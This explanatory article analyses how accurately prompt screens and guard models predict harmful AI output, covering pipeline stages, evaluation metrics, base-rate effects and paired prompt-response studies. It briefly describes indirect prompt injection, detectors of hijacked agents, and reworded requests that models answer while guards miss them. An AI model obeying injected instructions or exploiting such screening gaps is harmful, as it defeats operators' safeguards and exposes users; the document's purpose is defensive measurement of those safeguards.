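# How well prompt screening predicts harmful output from AI models

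## What is prompt screening, and what is it asked to predict?

Prompt screening means deciding from a user's request alone, before an AI model generates anything, whether that request may proceed. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all do some prompt screening in the services they sell. The screen can be as simple as a list of forbidden words or as complex as a second AI model that labels requests safe or unsafe. The decision is always a prediction, because operators care about the text, image or code that would reach the user, which doesn't exist yet when the screen runs.

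Prompt screening can be wrong in two ways. A model may give a dangerous answer to an innocent question, or it may respond to a dangerous question with a refusal or with generalities that help nobody do harm. An operator who relies on the screen alone assumes that such cases are rare.

### The path of a request

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when a user types a question into a chat assistant that a company has built on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Bedrock first tests the question against every policy the company has switched on, all at once to save time. If the question fails, Bedrock drops the call to the model and returns a message that the company wrote in advance. If it passes, the model writes a response and Bedrock tests that too. If the response fails, Bedrock replaces it with the company's message or masks the sensitive parts.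 Otherwise, the user receives the response unchanged.

The stages differ in what they have to go on:

| Stage | Available material | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt screen | The request; in some services also earlier turns, files and search results | Pass, block, or hand over to another model |
| Model | Everything in its input, including the operator's instructions | Full answer, partial answer, or refusal |
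| Output check | What the model produced | Release, mask, cut off, or withhold |
| Exchange check | The request and the response together | The same as for an output check |

An output check is any test that an operator applies to the model's output, such as a classifier, an image filter or a program that analyses code. An exchange check is a classifier that reads the prompt and response together, which helps because some responses look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier built at Anthropic that first assesses the prompt alone, then judges the response in small batches as the model writes it.

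A refusal by the model is different from a block by the screen, even if the user can hardly tell them apart. For its image models, Google Cloud returns a refusal as ordinary text, while a block by a safety filter carries a code, with different codes for prompts and responses. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) make the same distinction for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. The distinction matters for prediction because a refusal is a harmless output, so blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway does not prevent any harmful output.

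Services differ in which stages they screen. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check by a language model, followed by a monitor that examines all text and images going into the generator and then the finished image. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier for suspected child abuse imagery that examines only the images in requests, not the model's output. Anthropic's own filters operate separately.

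### How a screen is built

The crudest screen is a word list, and AWS still offers word filters as one policy among several. Word lists can flag harmless prompts. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program but would be flagged by any list containing "kill". Users of Google's Imagen could encounter similar screening. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* reproduces an error message that attributes the problem to "sensitive words" and suggests rephrasing.

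Most current screens use trained classifiers. A classifier needs a list of harm categories and a threshold, the score above which the service acts. *Content filtering overview* lists four main categories for the models Microsoft hosts on Azure (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels from safe to high. By default, Microsoft sets the threshold at medium for both prompts and responses. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones, a trade-off researchers describe with precision and recall.

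Where the classifier is itself a separate model trained to label prompts, responses or both as safe or unsafe, it is a guard model. Meta released an early one in December 2023, and later guard models still follow much of its design. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 language models and trained it to classify conversations. Its input has four parts:

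- a list of harm categories, with a description of what each one permits and forbids;
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's;
- the conversation, which may run over several turns;
- the format of the verdict.

The verdict begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe verdict then lists the violated categories. The six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and other criminal planning. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so an operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it.

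Llama Guard can act as two classifiers, because an instruction sets whether it judges the user or the assistant. Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat these as separate tasks. They separated them because users mostly ask for information and assistants supply it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant advises stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. When Llama Guard judges an answer, it also receives the question, so it performs an exchange check, as defined above.

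Their training data also labelled prompts and responses separately. Meta's red team, staff who normally probe models for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs and marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses as unsafe. Even if every unsafe prompt received an unsafe response, at least 678 unsafe responses must have followed safe prompts. A screen that judged every prompt correctly would have let those responses through. These figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary traffic, because the prompts came from a collection about harmlessness and the researchers deliberately generated both cooperative and refusing responses.

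Newer guard models keep the two tasks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines them as judging whether the user's request is unsafe and whether the response is unsafe "given the prompt". The instructions printed in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) make the same division, with only the user's message in the input version and both the message and the answer in the output version. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 and 4, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, among others, for comparison. WildGuard adds a third label, for refusal. Rao and colleagues wanted it because a harm label cannot distinguish a proper answer from a needless refusal when both are harmless.

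### Harm in the prompt, in the output and in the world

Prompt harmfulness is whether a request asks for or contains something harmful, regardless of which model answers it. Output harmfulness is whether what a particular model produced is harmful under a stated policy. People often use one word for both, and screening makes this more likely because a guard model's label for the prompt is the only label available when the prompt is screened.

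*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier rules on illicit behaviour were based on the prompt. The model was to refuse if the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The newer rules are based on whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which depends on how detailed it is. If a user asks about car thieves' most effective strategies, the model may now give a broad overview of commonly known methods, but no working instructions. The prompt still matters when a user states a clear intent to do harm. The model should then decline to give even general information that it could otherwise provide.

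For harmful output to cause harm in the world, someone has to read it and either believe it or act on it successfully. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that severe harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons "requires a chain of successful steps", and the company places safeguards at several of them. Other material, such as abuse aimed at the reader, can cause harm in far fewer steps. Predicting harm from a prompt therefore takes at least two inferences, from prompt to output and from output to harm, and the evidence on the accuracy of prompt screening mostly concerns the first.

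### Four combinations of prompt and output

With two labels for the prompt and two for the output, a request can end in four ways.

| | Harmless output | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | A programmer asks how to kill a Python process and gets the right command. | A user asks how to buy a tiger and gets the advice to steal one. |
| Harmful prompt | A user asks how best to steal cars and gets a refusal or a vague overview. | A user asks for insults against an ethnic group and gets them. |

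A missed harm is a harmful output whose prompt passed the screen. A needless block is a blocked prompt that would have received a harmless output. Because both definitions depend on the output, even a guard model that labelled every prompt correctly would make both kinds of error, by passing the tiger question and blocking the car question. Mislabelled prompts, such as a blocked question about Python, add further errors.

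Some needless blocks do very little harm. A would-be thief who is blocked when the model would have refused anyway loses nothing the operator wanted to provide. But a novelist or a worried car owner who asks the same question loses a useful answer, and the screen may be unable to distinguish them from the thief.

Harmful requests often produce harmless results. When OpenAI tested its image service with prompts written to produce forbidden images, the larger of its two models produced a safe image for 77.0% of them. The safety system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% resulted in a forbidden image that would have reached the user. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these rates don't represent normal use.

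### What else the output depends on

The most obvious factor besides the prompt is which model receives it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran each of 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets 20 times on each of four fairly small open models. Average refusal rates ranged from 78.5% for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 92.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. A screen that uses only the prompt would have to make the same prediction for both models.

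OpenAI found a smaller effect in more realistic conditions. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger successor, write a new final reply. Compared with a matching simulation using GPT-5.5, forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% and forbidden responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI found no other significant change. Even with the same conversations, the base rate changed, meaning the share of all requests that would end in harm if nothing prevented it.

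Chance also affects the output. Language models normally pick each word at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely words. When Larsen varied the temperature and the random seed, the responses to between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Many of these prompts asked for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether compliance does harm. Even at temperature zero, where the choice of words should be fixed, responses to 5% to 12% of prompts changed. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding in the hardware and partly to inconsistency in the AI judge that labelled the answers. For prompts like these, a screen can at best estimate the probability that a particular run will produce harmful output.

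The model's input also includes system instructions and earlier turns of the conversation. Operators write the system instructions, which stay in force throughout the conversation and which the user may never read. OpenAI uses them, for example, to tell its models when to ask the user before taking a risky action on a computer, and developers can supply their own version. Earlier turns can change the meaning of a short follow-up like "and the next step?". OpenAI runs automated systems that search whole conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be visible at any single moment.

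Microsoft warns of "indirect attacks", in which a third party hides malicious instructions in a document or other material that the model will process. The user's own question may be innocent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including memory, files, connected applications and web search results, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. A "prompt" can therefore be one sentence or a hundred pages, and results for a screen that reads only the user's message may not apply to one that reads everything. Neither kind of screen can take account of a web page that the model fetches after the screen has run.

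### Why operators screen prompts anyway

Developers screen prompts mainly because it takes little compute, since a guard model can be far smaller than the model it protects. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that labels prompts and responses about as well as guard models with 23 to 90 times as many parameters, and handles 16 times as many requests in the same time.

Blocking a prompt before the model responds also saves the cost of generating a response. When Bedrock blocks a prompt, AWS charges the customer only for checking the prompt. When it blocks a response, the customer pays for both checks and for the response. In some categories, Anthropic doesn't charge for Fable 5 requests that are blocked before any output. It does charge for them in biology and two other categories, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

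A prompt screen also need not make the final decision. In one version of the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a classifier that uses little computation examines all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage takes some extra computation, but the user doesn't notice it. These classifiers examine whole exchanges, but an operator can arrange prompt screens in the same way.

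Finally, blocking a prompt stops the model from producing harmful text that could leak or get past a later filter. This matters most when a service streams its answers, showing each piece as the model completes it. On Azure, a streamed response continues until the filter detects a violation, and by then the user may have read the beginning.

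## How is the predictive power of a prompt screen measured?

Researchers measure how well a prompt screen predicts harmful output by comparing its decisions with what the model produces when nothing is blocked. They sort requests into four groups, according to whether the screen flagged the request and whether the output was harmful. The table below shows a hypothetical service with 100,000 requests, of which 500 would lead to harmful output. Its screen catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

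| | Harmful output | Harmless output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags the prompt | 400 | 1,990 (needless blocks) | 2,390 |
| Screen passes the prompt | 100 (missed harms) | 97,510 | 97,610 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

An operator cannot fill in the top row from ordinary logs, because a blocked prompt produces no output. Someone has to run those prompts with the screen off, as Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) did with two OpenAI models in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*.

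### What each measure hides

All the common measures except the area under a curve come from these four cells.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it hides when harm is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 400 / 2,390 | 16.7% | Missed harms: a screen that flags one prompt, correctly, scores 100% |
| Recall | 400 / 500 | 80% | Needless blocks: a screen that flags everything scores 100% |
| False positive rate | 1,990 / 99,500 | 2% | The number of needless blocks, which is large because harmless requests are so numerous |
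| Raw agreement | (400 + 97,510) / 100,000 | 97.9% | Almost everything: a screen that flags nothing scores 99.5% |
| Phi coefficient | see below | 0.36 | Which of the two errors is more common |
| Cohen's kappa | see below | 0.27 | How much of a low score is due to rarity alone |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It equals the product of the two cells where screen and output agree (400 × 97,510) minus the product of the other two (100 × 1,990), all divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Phi can reach 1 only if the screen flags exactly as many requests as end in harm. A screen that flags 2,390 requests when 500 end in harm cannot score above 0.45, even if it catches all 500. An operator who deliberately flags too many requests to avoid missing harm will therefore get a low phi.

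Kappa is raw agreement corrected for chance. If the screen flagged 2,390 requests at random, it would agree with the outcome 97.1% of the time, since nearly all requests are harmless and nearly all pass. Kappa is the agreement above that level (97.9% minus 97.1%) divided by the maximum possible agreement above it (100% minus 97.1%). In *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, Delgado and Tibau (2019) describe the resulting "prevalence paradox", in which kappa is low even though two sets of labels almost always agree. They also found unbalanced cases in which the worse of two classifiers gets the higher kappa, and prefer phi for comparing classifiers.

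Some researchers also report PABAK, a version of kappa that adjusts for prevalence. With two labels, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. The example screen scores 0.96 and a screen that flags nothing scores 0.99, so for rare harms PABAK, like raw agreement, can score a screen that flags nothing higher than one that flags some prompts.

### The base-rate problem

In the example, five out of six blocked requests are harmless, even though the screen correctly allows 98% of harmless requests. A much larger share of its blocks would be correct on a test set with a higher proportion of harmful requests. The next table varies only the base rate, with recall fixed at 80% and the false positive rate at 2%.

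| Base rate | Precision | Phi | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.6% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 81.6% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.05% | 2.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same is true of the screen in the example. Raising its recall from 80% to 100% would increase precision only from 16.7% to 20.1%, while cutting its false positive rate from 2% to 0.4% would increase precision to 50% with recall still at 80%.

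*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that watch AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control of them. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, one detector with a good overall score raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, its precision, the share of alerts that are true, would be 0.4%.

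Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, but the other measures in the table do. In *Mind your prevalence!*, Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) constructed an example from chemistry in which a classifier has lower recall and a higher false positive rate on a second dataset than on the first. Its phi, kappa and raw agreement all rise anyway, because 90% of the second dataset is positive, compared with 60% of the first. Comparing the phi of two screens tested on different data can therefore make the worse screen look better.

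Fortunately, an operator who knows recall (r), the false positive rate (f) and the base rate (h) can work out the precision to expect in service:

precision = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h))

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) shows how to convert a precision-recall curve measured at one proportion of harmful cases to another proportion. The conversion assumes that nothing else differs between the test and actual use. If harmful requests are also harder to recognise in actual use than in the test, recall will fall.

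### Scores over all thresholds

Most screens produce a score, and each threshold on that score gives a different two-by-two table. Researchers often summarize the results across all thresholds in one number. AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore 60 times what guessing gives when 0.5% of requests end in harm, but worse than guessing when half of them do.

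Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the ROC curve, which AUROC summarizes, can look deceptively good when harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that AUPRC is not always the better choice for rare events, although many researchers have concluded that it is. AUROC gives every false alarm the same weight, while AUPRC gives more weight to false alarms at thresholds where the classifier flags few cases. Correcting the order of two prompts near the top of the ranking therefore improves AUPRC more than the same correction lower down. Missed harms come from prompts that score below the threshold, so AUPRC can rise while the screen misses as many as before. AUPRC suits an operator who worries mostly about needless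 blocks.

An operator needs the screen's precision and recall at the threshold the service uses, together with the base rate, because neither area under the curve measures performance at that threshold.

### The ceiling on any prompt-only predictor

A better screen would improve all of these measures, but no screen that uses only the prompt can predict every output correctly, because the same prompt can produce a harmful output on one run and a harmless one on the next.

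Let q(x) be the chance that prompt x yields a harmful output from a given model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this kind of quantity an "elicitation probability" and define it as the share of sampled outputs that show the behaviour being studied. Many of the queries they tested had values above zero but below 0.01. The average of q over all prompts is the base rate, h.

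*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (Nakatani and Hashimoto, 2026) sets out the central step in deriving the ceiling. It does so for medical forecasts, but the step holds for any yes-or-no outcome.

1. Write Y = 1 for a harmful output and Y = 0 for a harmless one. The variance of Y is h(1 − h).
2. Suppose a screen predicts p(x) for each prompt. Its average squared error, the average of (Y − p)², is the sum of two parts: the average of q(1 − q) and the average of (p − q)².
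3. The screen affects only the second part, which falls to zero when p equals q. The best predictor is therefore q(x) itself. The first part is chance, and remains however good the screen is.
4. Subtract that remainder from the total variance. Because h is the average of q, what is left is the average of q² minus h², which is the variance of q.

The best possible screen therefore explains a share Var(q) / (h(1 − h)) of the variance in the outcome. The square root of this share is the highest correlation that any prediction from the prompt can have with the outcome, so it is also an upper limit on the phi of a screen that only passes or blocks prompts.

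Suppose 2% of prompts are risky, with q = 0.4, and the other 98% are nearly safe, with q = 0.002. Then:

- h = 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002, or about 0.01;
- Var(q) = 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.4 − 0.002)², or about 0.0031;
- h(1 − h) is about 0.0099.

The best screen explains about 31% of the variance in the outcome, and its correlation with the outcome is at most 0.56. In 100,000 requests, a screen that recognised every risky prompt would block 2,000, of which 800 would have ended in harm and 1,200 would not. Another 196 harmful outputs would come from the 98,000 prompts that passed. Precision would be 40% and recall 80%, and further training could not improve either without worsening the other.

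*Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) proves that ranking measures also have a ceiling: the dataset determines the highest possible AUROC, and a classifier reaches it only by ranking cases in order of their true probability. In the example, that maximum is about 0.90, which is a good score, but the screen would still be wrong about most of the requests it blocked.

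The ceiling depends on how much q varies between prompts. A perfect screen would be possible if each prompt always or never produced harm, so that q was always 0 or 1, but the prompt would be useless for prediction if q were the same for every prompt. Real models fall between these extremes. In Larsen's repeated runs, responses to an average of 19.4% of prompts changed category at temperature 1.0, more than twice the share at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature therefore probably makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, though not necessarily safer.

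A screen that also reads the system instructions, or that its developer tuned to one model, can have a higher ceiling than a general one, because Nakatani and Hashimoto show that the best predictor never explains less when it has more information. The choice of model alone can matter a great deal. *ForeSight* (2026) put the same 550 prompts from one test set to two open models of similar size and had three AI judges label the finished responses. All three judges labeled 159 responses from Llama 3.1 8B as harmful, compared with 9 from Qwen3 8B. By that standard, a screen that flagged exactly the 159 prompts that drew harmful responses from Llama would be perfect for Llama, but its precision for Qwen would be at most 6%.

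### Labels and samples

The measures above are only as reliable as the labels and prompts used to calculate them. Many studies treat a person's or dataset's label for a prompt as the decision an ideal screen would make, so the labelling rule can change the result before anyone tests a screen. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) took its prompt labels from existing datasets. "Malicious" meant a harmful instruction in one dataset and a prompt injection, an attempt to override the model's instructions, in two others. An injection that makes a customer-service bot write a harmless poem is malicious under the second definition. Some disagreement between prompt and output labels in such data therefore comes from the definitions, and no screen could remove it.

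A screen's precision also depends on the cut-off for harm. Hu and colleagues graded severity on four levels, and 141 of their 1,250 responses were above the lowest. Only 46 were at medium or higher, where Microsoft's Azure filter starts to block by default. Raising the cut-off by one level would therefore reduce the base rate by two-thirds, which would lower the precision of any screen that kept the same recall and false positive rate.

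Responses also need their own labels. An annotator who has just marked a prompt as dangerous may judge the response too harshly, which makes prompts seem better predictors than they are. Labels can also miss harm when the rule for responses refers to the user's intent. Mishra and colleagues asked their AI judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Under that rule, advice to steal a tiger from a zoo could count as safe, because the user only asked how to buy one. The rule leaves out much of the harm that starts from innocent prompts, which is the harm a prompt screen is most likely to miss.

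Labelling a response independently means judging it under a stated policy, whatever verdict the prompt received. Judges can see the prompt, since some responses make no sense without it. They may still disagree, as the three judges in *ForeSight* did on 122 of the 550 Llama responses. The paper's main experiments kept only the unanimous cases, which gives cleaner labels but leaves out the borderline responses that an operator would still have to handle.

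Few test sets resemble real traffic. Researchers need enough harmful cases to measure recall, so they write or collect prompts that are much more dangerous than average. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for a filter on a deliberately difficult test set, and warns against applying these figures to production traffic.

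Adjusting for the base rate doesn't fully solve this, because the harmless prompts also differ between tests. With attacks fixed at 2% of cases, the detector of hijacked agents described above had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. A prompt screen will similarly look better when tested against recipes and homework questions than against questions from nurses, novelists and security engineers.

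### Why a benchmark of labelled prompts is not enough

Developers usually test guard models on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Recall on such a benchmark is the share of harmful prompts that the screen flags. An operator needs to know what share of harmful outputs come from prompts that the screen flags, which can differ widely from recall on the benchmark.

A developer who chooses a screen by its benchmark recall can pick the one that prevents fewer harmful outputs. For example, a model might refuse 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and answer the other 50 harmfully. Screen A flags 940 of the refused prompts and 10 of the answered ones, so its recall is 95%, but it prevents only 20% of the harmful outputs. Screen B flags 850 of the refused prompts and all 50 of the answered ones, so its recall is 90%, but it prevents every harmful output.

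In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) gave Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, eight times each. Gemma answered only 60 of the requests even once as originally worded, so recall on these sets mostly measures how well a guard model catches requests that Gemma would have refused anyway.

Karne then tested four guard models on reworded versions of the requests, with thresholds set so that each guard flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. In the version that Gemma answered most often, it answered 340 of the 647 requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered. WildGuard flagged 63% and 47%, although its AUROC for telling the harmful requests from ordinary prompts was 0.96. The other two guards also did worse on the answered requests, one of them only slightly. Karne found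 the same pattern with a second model, Qwen3-32B. Not every answer is harmful, but two AI graders agreed that Gemma gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests that it refused in one wording and answered in another.

When a screen passes a prompt labelled harmless, the benchmark counts a success, even if the model's answer would have been harmful. The benchmark contains no model outputs, so it can't be used to count these missed harms.

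## In text, how closely does harm in a response follow harm in its prompt?

In chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, harm in the response follows harm in the prompt only loosely. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft found that 13% of harmful prompts got a harmful response, compared with 8% of harmless prompts. The link was closer in older language models, which had no such training, and it remains close in some products today.

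### Models that only continue text

Before chat assistants, language models continued the text they received. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split about 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and used the first halves as prompts for five such models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt. They scored the prompts and continuations with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful, and called a text toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

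Depending on the model, 82% to 90% of toxic prompts and 44% to 60% of non-toxic prompts led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. A perfect screen for toxic prompts would have passed all of the non-toxic ones. Both results look more alarming than they are because each prompt had 25 attempts. If all non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, a 3% chance of toxic text on each attempt would produce it at least once for about half of them. For toxic prompts, an 8% chance would be enough to match the results.

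In the original human-written sentences, a more toxic first half went with a very slightly less toxic second half (a correlation of −0.08). Gehman and colleagues explain that the toxic words are usually confined to one half. The toxicity of the models' continuations followed that of their prompts more closely than in the human-written sentences. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of a later Google model's continuations also rose closely with that of its prompts.

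Developers have since trained their models to answer requests instead of continuing them, and to refuse some. Many researchers now judge harm against a content policy, which can cover polite instructions for a crime as well as insults.

### What chat logs can show

For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared publicly. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 2.9% of the users' messages and 3.2% of the responses. The paper also cites rates from two older collections. In WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations, 6.05% of users' messages and 5.18% of responses were flagged. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where visitors could try many models, the rates were 3.08% and 4.12%.

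Such rates don't show which responses followed which messages, but they can set a minimum for how many flagged responses followed unflagged messages. The classifier flagged 6.3% of Grok's responses but only 4.0% of its users' messages. Since each response follows one message, at least a third of the flagged responses must have followed unflagged messages. This result depends on the classifier. A different one, Detoxify, flagged more of the users' messages (5.2%) than of Grok's responses (3.7%), so its rates set no minimum.

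Yan and colleagues also averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and of the model's responses in each conversation. On all five services, conversations with more toxic users had more toxic responses, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. These are much higher than most of the correlations in the studies below, but they aren't directly comparable, because a rank correlation uses the order of all conversations, including the great majority that no operator would block. It rises if a chat about true crime scores slightly higher than a chat about gardening on both sides, even though both are acceptable. The model's responses can also affect how toxic the user's messages are, because users write their later messages in reply to the model.

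The subject of a conversation probably explains much of this correlation. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) compared toxicity scores for prompts and responses by type of task. The correlation was strong when users asked about toxic subjects or wanted toxic text translated, as one would expect, since the response has to deal with the same material. The paper still concludes that a prompt's toxicity score may not reliably predict the response's toxicity.

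### Microsoft's paired labels

Testing how well a prompt predicts its response requires a separate label for each, on the same scale. Hu and colleagues asked trained annotators to write 1,250 English prompts covering hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In the final labels, 396 prompts were safe, 236 were low severity, 274 medium and 344 high. GPT-4 answered 289 of the prompts and GPT-5.1 the rest, with no system instructions and Microsoft's content filters switched off. The annotators then labelled the responses independently of the prompts. Two people labelled 571 of the pairs separately and settled their disagreements with two further reviewers, and one of them then labelled the remaining pairs using the resulting guidance.

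The response was less severe than the prompt in 61.0% of pairs, equally severe in 35.8% and more severe in 3.2%. In most of the equally severe pairs, both the prompt and the response were safe. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 89.3% got a less severe response, and nearly all of those responses were completely safe.

If any severity above safe counts as harmful, the published counts give this table:

| | Harmful response | Harmless response | Total |
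|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 109 | 745 | 854 |
| Harmless prompt | 32 | 364 | 396 |
| Total | 141 | 1,109 | 1,250 |

A screen that recognised every harmful prompt would have a precision of 0.128 and a recall of 0.773. It would make about seven needless blocks for every correct one and still miss nearly a quarter of the harmful responses. Hu and colleagues don't report a phi coefficient for this table, but their counts give a phi of about 0.07. That is low even compared with 0.24, the highest phi possible here given that six times as many prompts as responses were harmful.

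The annotators deliberately wrote a dangerous mix of prompts, so an operator can't expect the same precision or recall in a live service. Many of the harmless prompts came close to a sensitive subject, which probably explains why as many as 8% of them got a harmful response.

Such a screen would miss the 32 harmful responses to harmless prompts, but 29 of these were of low severity, three were medium and none was high. If only responses of medium or high severity count as harmful, 43 of the 46 harmful responses followed a prompt with at least some harm in it. Recall rises to 93%, while precision falls to 5%. This is the best case for prompt screening in these data, although it rests on only 46 responses.

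After adjusting for the severity of the prompts, Hu and colleagues estimated that 11.8% of GPT-4's responses and 11.2% of GPT-5.1's were harmful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Matching prompts and responses by category

The correlation is higher when the prompt and response must be harmful in the same way. In the next table, a prompt counts as harmful only in its own category. The phi values are again calculated from the published counts.

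| Category | Harmful prompts | Precision | Recall | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 189 | 24.9% (47 of 189) | 81.0% (47 of 58) | 0.41 |
| Self-harm | 106 | 11.3% (12 of 106) | 66.7% (12 of 18) | 0.25 |
| Violence | 230 | 8.3% (19 of 230) | 57.6% (19 of 33) | 0.17 |
| Hate | 329 | 7.3% (24 of 329) | 64.9% (24 of 37) | 0.15 |

Part of the increase comes from the screen telling subjects apart, which is easier than predicting whether the model will comply. Every harmful prompt in the study belonged to just one category, so the comparison group for sexual prompts includes hundreds of prompts about hate, violence and self-harm. Hardly any of those would lead to sexual text, whether or not the model complied.

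Prompts with sexual content led to harmful responses two to three times as often as prompts in the other categories, a difference larger than chance would explain. Most of these responses were as severe as the prompt. A screen would therefore be more useful for sexual content than for hate, but three out of four prompts it blocked would not have led to a harmful response.

The figures for hate may reflect how responses were labeled as much as how the models behaved. Hu and colleagues note that the harmful responses in this category tended to be refutations or counter-speech that repeated the hateful wording to argue against it. An operator who allows counter-speech would count fewer of these responses as harmful, and precision for hate would fall below 7.3%.

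### How responses become worse than their prompts

In 40 of the 1,250 pairs, the response was more severe than the prompt. Hu and colleagues read these cases and found two patterns.

They call one of them unsolicited elaboration, where the model adds harmful detail that the user did not ask for. In their example, the prompt is a single sentence stating that the thumbscrew is a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. The annotators labelled the prompt safe in every category. The model agreed with the statement, then explained how the device crushed its victims' fingers, what injuries it caused and how interrogators used it to extract confessions. The annotators rated this response medium severity for violence. No screen could reasonably have blocked the prompt, since the same sentence could appear in a school history book.

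The other pattern is compliance escalation, where the prompt is already harmful and the response is more severe. In one case, a user listed the bondage equipment they enjoyed, which the annotators rated as sexual content of medium severity. The model responded with safety advice for each item, such as how to avoid restricting someone's breathing, in enough detail that the annotators rated the response as high severity. Eight of the 40 cases followed this pattern, and all eight responses were fully relevant to the prompt.

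The remaining 32 cases started from safe prompts. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 65% and 90%.

Neither example is obviously dangerous. Both responses exceeded the severity scale's limits on detail, but a museum would want the first answer and a sexual health service might well want the second. An operator with a looser policy would record fewer missed harms from the same outputs.

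### The same test on six models

Microsoft can't release the 1,250 pairs, so Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 600 public prompts. Of these, 450 came from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse safe requests that look dangerous, and 150 came from Do-Not-Answer, which collects requests that a responsible model should decline. Six models answered all 600, and GPT-5 labelled both the prompts and the responses. The phi values are calculated from the published rates.

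| Model | Harmful prompts with a harmful response | Harmless prompts with a harmful response | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 6.3% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 27.0% | 14.0% | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 9.2% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 8.3% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17.2% | 14.0% | 0.04 |
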